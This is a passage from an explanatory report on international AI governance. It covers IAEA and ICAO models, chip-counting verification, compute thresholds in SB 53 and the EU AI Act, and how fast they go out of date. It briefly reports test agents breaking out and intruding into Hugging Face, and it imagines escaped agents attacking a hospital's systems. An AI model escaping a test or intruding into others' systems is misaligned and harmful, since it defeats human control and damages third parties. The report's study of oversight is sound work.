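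The IAEA's real powers concern weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They must also let the agency check that nobody is diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. The checks, known as safeguards, work a little like an audit of a warehouse:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility.
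2. Each operator records what arrives, what leaves and what the plant uses up, and the government sends the accounts to the agency.
3. About once a year, the operator takes stock. Inspectors count items, weigh and sample some of them, and compare the results with the accounts.
4. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anybody has opened a container or moved fuel.
5. If the government cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can declare it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

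The central calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 110 kg and ends with 507 kg. Then 3 kg are missing. The agency estimates that a country might need about 8 kg for a first bomb, and 3 kg could easily be a measurement error or plutonium stuck in the pipes. But a large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg a year. If its measurements are off by 1%, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. This is one reason the inspectors also need cameras and seals.

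Inspectors also need to know where to look. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium at sites it had never declared, while the material it had declared passed inspection. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take samples there. Each country decides whether to accept it.

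Catching a violation doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's plutonium accounts didn't add up, and in 1993 it reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006.

### How other countries enforce ICAO's standards

Aviation's gentler system may suit AI better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes minimum standards for areas including pilots' licences, aircraft and airports. It does not certify aircraft and cannot ground an airline.

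The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless most member states object. Each country then puts it into its own law. A country that wants to depart from the standard must notify ICAO, so that others know what to expect. ICAO also audits the national regulators. It checks whether a country has the necessary laws, enough trained inspectors, and a working system for licensing airlines and correcting hazards. It then publishes how well the country complies.

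The pressure to meet ICAO standards comes from other countries. Trager and colleagues describe how the American regulator, the FAA, itself assesses foreign regulators and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator doesn't meet those standards. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum.

For example, the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico changed its aviation law and got its rating back in September 2023. ICAO and its members also help regulators that are failing. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train the regulator's staff.

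### The institutions proposed in 2023

Six days after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he and two colleagues called for an international authority in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a model. Companies could start by voluntarily following the rules it was likely to set, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. Altman and his colleagues wanted the authority to deal with threats to humanity's survival and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

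This proposal is more ambitious than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. An authority that can restrict deployment is much closer to a world licensing body, which nuclear power has never had. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for the United States was far weaker, since it wanted CAISI to test models but not block them.

Ho and colleagues separated the jobs that people had been bundling together, and sketched four institutions:

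| Institution | Existing example | Job | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate science panel (IPCC) | Report what experts agree on | Little settled science, and political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, the IAEA | Set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance | Standards that age quickly, and states that won't join |
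| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | The same models can be dangerous |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Pool researchers and computing power for safety research | Getting access to companies' models without draining their safety teams |

Only the Governance Organization would regulate, but the Collaborative could give countries a reason to accept the Governance Organization's rules. The IAEA began with a similar bargain, in which countries accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

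The UN now has something close to the Commission, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. The panel's first brief, in September, dealt with the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Researchers had long thought that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a bad goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and co-wrote the 2023 paper with Ho, said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel can make such dangers harder for governments to deny, but it has no power to make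 anyone act on them.

### Certifying countries

Trager and his colleagues proposed a regulator modelled mainly on ICAO. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country's regulator would oversee the companies. To be certified, a country might have to license frontier models above a compute threshold such as 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would check that the country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

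Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a country only if it bans imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and bans sales of advanced chips to those countries. Governments usually hope that somebody else will punish an offender, but under this rule a government that wanted to spare one would have to break its own law or get the international rules changed.

Suppose an imaginary country, Tarsia, earns its certificate in 2029 and uses cheap electricity to attract data centres. Larch trains the next version of Heron there. Two years later, auditors find that Tarsia's regulator has four inspectors and approved Heron without reading the test results. They also find a data centre with 6,000 chips whose owner has never asked customers what they are training.

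The organisation publishes the findings, gives Tarsia six months to correct the problems and offers to send its own inspectors to Larch. Larch threatens to leave, so the government does nothing and loses its certificate. Certified countries then stop buying Heron. A German carmaker that used Heron to design its brakes has to redo the work or lose most of its export markets, and chip companies cancel their deliveries to Tarsia. The government will probably hire more inspectors soon, without anyone having to ask the Security Council for help.

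But customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips far more easily than they can find out which model designed a brake. Larch might also move its sales office to a certified country and hide where it trained the model. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further before they worked well for software.

The plan would be much more likely to fail if the offender were a large country. The United States could not earn a certificate today, because it has no federal law that licenses models, developers or data centres. European hospitals, banks and software companies depend on American AI, so a European ban would hurt Europe badly and invite retaliation. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few important markets left, many others could follow. They do have some evidence for using trade, since a 2022 study found that international treaties with trade provisions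 were more likely to achieve their aims. But a threat to close a market is much more believable against Tarsia than against the United States.

### What inspectors would count

Uranium is well suited to inspection because it is scarce, physical and essential to the activity inspectors want to control. A model's weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by comparing the amount on record with the amount present, but the same comparison would show no loss after weights were copied.

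Most proposals would therefore count chips. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so a registry could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and inspectors could compare the chips in the building with the purchase records. Large training runs also use a lot of electricity. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second and might average 40% of that in training. In 90 days, one chip would do

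(4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations,

so a run of 10^26 would take about 32,000 chips. They would need as much power as more than 30,000 American homes, which would be hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

Counting chips doesn't show what their owner is doing with them, since the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and that the developer keep a record of the training run. An inspector could collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips, repeat short stretches of the training and check whether the results matched. The method would need secure chips and cooperative owners, and governments haven't tried it on the scale a treaty would require.

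This gets harder if dangerous models need less compute. A hidden data centre with 1,000 H100s, just small enough to escape Trager's licence, would take about eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. If better methods allowed a company to train an equally capable model with 10^25 operations, the same data centre could finish in less than ten months. Faster chips would shorten that further.

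In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted anonymously, called this terrible news for agreements that rely on compute. One of them, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication could help secret projects. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used more than 10^26 operations. Another reader concluded that a pause under such an agreement could not last as long as its designers hoped.

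That last conclusion seems about right. Counting chips can still expose a country that secretly tries to build the world's most powerful model, but it protects less and less against somebody who wants to reproduce last year's.

Inspectors could watch smaller sites, but they would have to visit many more of them. ControlAI's proposed data-centre licence for the United States would start at 10^17 operations per second, or only about 100 H100s. The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would cover clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Universities and ordinary companies own clusters of that size, so the inspections would reach well beyond frontier developers.

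### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so, though they have become much more interested in the idea of an international body.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. That month, China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, Mills reports.

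Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold. Finland's president published their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. Germany, Canada and South Africa signed it, but the United States and China did not, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026).

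Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention, a broad treaty that governments could add detailed agreements to later. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan also saw a possible need for a technical standards body, and gave the IAEA as one example. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt.

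On 9 November, nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They promised to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promised to build in ways to shut down models they control, including during training. The declaration doesn't create an agency, and its signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

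Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned the public's trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

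Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is less keen on the comparison, and opposed global control of AI in an interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), the Russian scholar Vadim Kozyulin called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

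### Where the US-China talks stand

An agency without the United States and China would have little to inspect, since their companies build nearly all the most capable models. The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said such talks could give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably expects to learn the same about the United States.

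When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on the benefits and risks of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that month on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

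The incident channel could be useful soon. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would urgently want to know whether it was under attack. But the announcements include no common safety standard and no right to inspect. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. A channel can therefore come before real limits, but AI companies would release many models during a similar wait.

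### Sovereignty, secrecy and slowness

Powerful countries rarely let foreigners inspect their most valuable technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to accept the safeguards that bind its other members, though all five open some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI treaty with the same exemption would require inspections in countries such as Brazil but not in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI.

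Certifying countries partly answers this objection, because American officials would inspect American companies and foreigners would examine only the officials' work. The countries with the most advanced AI could also have guaranteed seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear countries do at the IAEA. This would make membership easier to accept, but Congress would still have to create a regulator for the foreigners to examine.

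Inspectors might also steal secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Changing the rules could also expose secrets. If an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the international compute threshold should fall, but explaining why could reveal the discovery to Chinese competitors. A regulator could estimate the improvement from the compute a model used and its test scores, without seeing the method. The United States could also recommend a lower threshold without giving its reasons, or brief only the organisation's director and a few staff, as governments do when they give intelligence to the IAEA. But Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that an unexplained American recommendation was meant to slow them down.

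The complaint that international bodies are slow has some historical support. Governments signed ICAO's founding convention in 1944, but ICAO did not begin regular audits of all its members until 1999. The IAEA was 40 years old when it got the protocol for finding secret nuclear sites. A frontier AI agency that took decades to develop its inspections would be useless.

Some bodies have moved much faster. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in July 1989, and it issued 40 recommendations the following April. It added rules on terrorist financing less than two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has no founding treaty, started with 16 members, and now puts countries with weak controls on public lists that banks take seriously. Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of countries could deal with urgent AI risks first in the same way.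 The signatories of the September call could begin by agreeing on tests and making them a condition of selling frontier models in their markets. They would have to accept going without any model that Washington or Beijing refused to submit.

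## How fast fixed rules about AI go out of date

Nearly every scheme described so far, from California's disclosure law to an international agency, uses a training compute threshold to decide which models it covers. Compute thresholds appear in more laws than any other fixed rule about AI, so they are a good test of the complaint that fixed rules go out of date quickly.

### Where the numbers came from

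President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made 10^26 operations the American number. The EU chose a lower one a few months later.

| Text | Adopted | Compute threshold | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | None |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 10^25 | None, but the Commission can add models below the line |
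| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue, for the main duties |

Biden's order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training runs, security and safety test results to the government. At the time, no model was publicly known to have reached that threshold. By April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) put the number of publicly available models above it at two, with about 30 above 10^25.

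President Trump had revoked the order by then, on his first day in office. The Biden administration also put 10^26 into an export rule in its last week, which the new administration dropped four months later. The first two American uses of the number therefore ended for political reasons, before technology could make them obsolete. The states then wrote the same number into statutes, which are harder to repeal.

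*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. It relies on scaling laws, the regular relationship researchers had found between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts text. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Evading a threshold is also partly self-defeating, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets.

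Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as an initial filter because they didn't think it measured danger very well. A developer that exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the required safeguards would depend on the test results. They knew that better training methods would weaken the link between compute and risk, but expected this to happen gradually.

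### Capable models below the threshold

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train is as much a problem for California's law as for an international agency. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the company's training compute.

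California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. (Reinforcement learning, or RL, is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.) If Larch uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on RL, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so its model qualifies as a frontier model.

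backslashN points out that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said the figure included the second stage. By that figure, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under Californian law.

Anthropic probably still has duties under SB 53, which applies to any developer that has trained a frontier model or started to. The word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model was above the threshold. The company would then have to keep its safety framework, but it would not have to publish reports on new models below the threshold. The definition of a critical safety incident also refers to frontier models. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, so Californians haven't lost much yet.

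A company that trained only efficient models would escape the law altogether. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation its training took

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. A month later DeepSeek built a reasoning model on top of it that rivalled the best OpenAI was then selling.

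The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act includes what a developer spends on generating synthetic training data, according to a recital that explains how to read the threshold. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. If a company used a very large model to generate training data for a small one, the small model might fall below California's threshold but above the EU's. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, dealt with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

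Heim and Koessler had advised lawmakers to count only the original training run. Later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, so counting them didn't seem worth the effort. This was sensible in 2024, but RL soon became much more important, and California's drafters were right to ignore that part of the advice. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from RL.

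### How fast the compute requirement falls

To estimate the effect of better training methods, researchers ask how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same level of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, for each model. They then assumed that

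*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is the model's training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta had used the same methods at several sizes, so the differences in capability came from compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

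e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with only 10^25 after

ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By about April 2027, a company should be able to use a tenth of the compute to reproduce a model that only just qualified as a frontier model when the law took effect. The copy would not be a frontier model under the law.

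The factor of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, since the Llama 3.1 models alone would imply a factor of about 20, while the two older generations would imply four or five.

Other estimates also differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of running a model with a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold of this to better algorithms. Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on whichever model has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

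| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 can do the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

MIRI's figure is much higher than other estimates partly because it measures how quickly other companies catch up with the leaders, and they can learn from the leaders' published methods and sometimes from their models' answers. Catching up is still the right thing to measure for a threshold, because the main worry about a fixed number is that a second or third company will get the same abilities while staying below it.

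Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that some of these estimates may be too low. Researchers outside the companies have to guess how much compute went into the leading closed models. If they overestimated it more for recent models than for old ones, they attributed some improvements to compute that actually came from better methods. Even by the slowest estimate in the table, the number stays useful for about two years, and a bill often takes at least that long to pass.

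### Too many models above the threshold

A threshold can also catch far more models than intended, because developers keep buying more chips. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 operations, they forecast between 45 and 148 models, with a median of 81.

Kumar and Manning assumed that the world's computing power for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in the following two years. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, and counted how many models exceeded each threshold. In 2023, about nine-tenths of training compute went into models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest.

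The forecast includes Chinese models that the law wouldn't cover because nobody offers them in Europe, and it leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may have duties of their own. The database behind it also misses many lesser-known models, but it relies on public estimates of training compute, which Kaplan says were too high in Anthropic's case. If other companies also used less compute than estimated, fewer models will cross the threshold than Kumar and Manning expected, and more of the dangerous ones will stay below it.

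Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, also concluded from its own projections that a regulator will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. An office set up to examine a dozen models a year could not examine 80 with the same care, and might end up reviewing all of them only briefly.

A threshold of 10^25 operations would affect small companies too, because training runs of that size are no longer expensive. If an H100 chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and a run of 10^25 about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years as chips and training methods improved.

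David Sacks's main argument against Anthropic's proposals is that a fixed compute threshold would go out of date. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he added that this was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs that leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

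Four days later, Kaplan's figures weakened Sacks's second remark. If Congress raised the threshold to where Sacks places the frontier, it would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026. Sacks's first remark is stronger. A threshold of 10^25 will eventually catch ordinary start-ups, and only a test of revenue or spending, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, would keep them out.

Heim and Koessler give reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it because methods have improved, or raise it because evidence shows that models of a certain size are harmless or because more small developers exceed it. Society might also get better at defending itself, which would make an old model less dangerous than it was at release.

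The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. A model that can help a beginner make a pathogen will be just as dangerous in 2029, unless defences have improved, so a law against that danger has to cover smaller and smaller training runs. But a law meant to give the government an early look at new abilities only needs to cover the newest and largest models, so its threshold should rise. California's law uses one number for both purposes. Even a perfectly chosen number would now be getting too high for the first purpose and too low for the second.

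Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would help with the second purpose. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Developers would lose some legal certainty, because they might not know how large a rival's latest run was. The threshold would also miss an efficient model far below the frontier that could still help somebody make a pathogen.

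### Measuring the model instead

If compute is a poor proxy because methods improve, a law could instead use a measure that accounts for better methods. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers voluntarily use one such measure, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model that has finished the first stage of training predicts text it has not seen.

The model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so in this example the perplexity is 2. A lower loss or perplexity means a better model, however much compute went into it.

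Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models' behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he argued that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss doesn't depend on RL, so companies that reached the limit would have a reason to put their effort into RL, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also find better training methods while they waited, so their models might improve suddenly once developers agreed to loosen the limit.

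A limit on loss could also go out of date very quickly. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If a legislature had set a limit in 2025 at 0.05 below the best model's loss, developers would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but about four months at the new one.

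Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could cheat by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would have terrible perplexity on ordinary text because it would be badly wrong whenever a Z came up, but it could still write software or plan an attack. Even so, they think a perplexity limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe), because the limit is at least a concrete number. They would support it as one measure among several.

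Kaplan's argument against relying on loss alone applies equally to compute. Any single number leaves out some way of making a model more capable, and a legal limit gives companies another reason to look for it. A combination of measures would be harder to get around, but a legislature would have to keep more numbers up to date.

### The AI Act's missing chapter

The European Union had a different problem. The draft AI Act that the European Commission published in April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. It regulated AI by use. A few uses, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal. Systems for tasks such as screening job applicants or assessing credit would count as high-risk and face strict requirements. Chatbots would have to disclose that they were machines, and nearly all other uses would face no new requirements.

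A general-purpose model isn't built for one particular use, so it fitted none of these categories well. At the time of the draft, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for almost a year, but few legislators thought of regulating such models separately until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Parliament and the Council then added duties for the models themselves, and they added the compute threshold during the final negotiations in late 2023. The act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the draft.

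The draft's categories of use, by contrast, held up fairly well. Screening job applicants was sensitive in 2021 and still is, whatever kind of software does it. But the draft also assumed that a developer would know what its system was for, and that assumption failed.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards explaining how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 on new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those inside products such as machinery. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the Commission got its enforcement powers a year later, both as originally planned.

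Critics of fixed rules often cite this history, but the missing chapter supports their case much more than the delay does. The fixed date proved wrong because experts took too long to write the technical standards, which are the part of the system meant to keep up with technology. Companies also lobbied hard for more time, as they might have done under any kind of law.

### When a fixed rule pays for itself

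Kaplow's comparison of fixed rules and broad duties helps to show how much a short life matters. Suppose that a fixed rule costs 30 to write, in thousands of dollars, and 1 each time somebody applies it. A broad duty costs only 6 to write, but each application costs 4. After *n* cases the two cost the same when

30 + *n* = 6 + 4*n*,

so *n* = 8. With four cases a year, the rule has to last two years before it is worth having.

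A rule that goes out of date quickly can still cost less than a broad duty if it covers enough cases. If better training methods make the rule useless after 15 months, then at four cases a year it will have covered only five cases and cost 35, compared with 26 for the duty. At 12 cases a year, it would cover 15 cases in that time and cost 45, compared with 66 for the duty.

The number of cases a rule covers depends on what it decides. A compute threshold applies every time somebody trains a large model. If developers train about 15 such models a year, as Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier, the threshold pays for itself in just over six months. A rule that said exactly how to protect a model against misuse would cost more to write and might become obsolete within weeks, when somebody found a new way around the safeguard. This is a good economic reason to divide the work as Heim and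 Koessler do, using a fixed number to determine who must come forward and leaving what they must do to later judgment.

A rule gives more and more wrong answers as it ages, while everybody goes on obeying it, but the calculation assumes that it gives the right answer until the day it expires. If an old threshold misclassifies one model in five, and each mistake costs 20, mistakes add an average of 4 per case. That raises the rule's cost to 5 per case, so it never becomes cheaper overall than the duty. For a model that could help kill thousands of people, a mistake would cost vastly more than 20, and the expense of writing rules would hardly matter in comparison.

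Broad duties lead to mistakes too. Kaplow pointed out that people may guess what the law requires when finding out is expensive. A small developer without a legal department might guess badly under a duty of "reasonable care", but it can check its training compute against a threshold of 10^26 operations in an afternoon.

### Duties that last

Some parts of a statute can stay useful for decades. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their personal data. By 2018 every other state had one. Meanwhile, hackers moved from stolen laptops and simple intrusions to ransomware and attacks on cloud services. The duty to report still applied because it depended on what had happened to the data, so the legislature did not need to predict how thieves would get it.

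The law's list of protected data did go out of date. At first it covered a name together with a social security number, a driving licence number or the details of a financial account. California later added medical information, passwords for online accounts, fingerprints and genetic data. But each addition was a short amendment to a law that already worked.

The reporting duties in SB 53 are less than a year old, so it is too early to say that they have aged well, but the early signs are good. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report, describes the law as an inspiration for New York's and Illinois's laws. So far, a state that wants to go further has kept the reporting duties and added to them. On 18 November, California published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, whose expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the proposal for regulatory markets.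 According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for more incident reporting, mandatory state standards, independent testing at every stage and the power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

These proposals came less than 11 months after the law took effect, but they deal with what the state can do after it learns of a danger. Nobody is proposing that developers stop reporting incidents, so the timing need not mean that the law went out of date at once. Reporting lasts partly because the law requires so little. A duty to publish a safety plan of one's own design has almost no technical content, so it can hardly become technically obsolete.

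Revenue tests last longer than compute tests because inflation weakens a dollar threshold much more slowly than technical progress weakens a compute threshold. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. Inflation has since cut the real value of that sum to about an eighth, and bankers complain that they now have to report ordinary payments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls six-fold a year, it falls to an eighth in 14 months. Accountants also know how to measure revenue, and a company that hid its income to avoid an AI law would be in trouble with its investors and the tax authorities.

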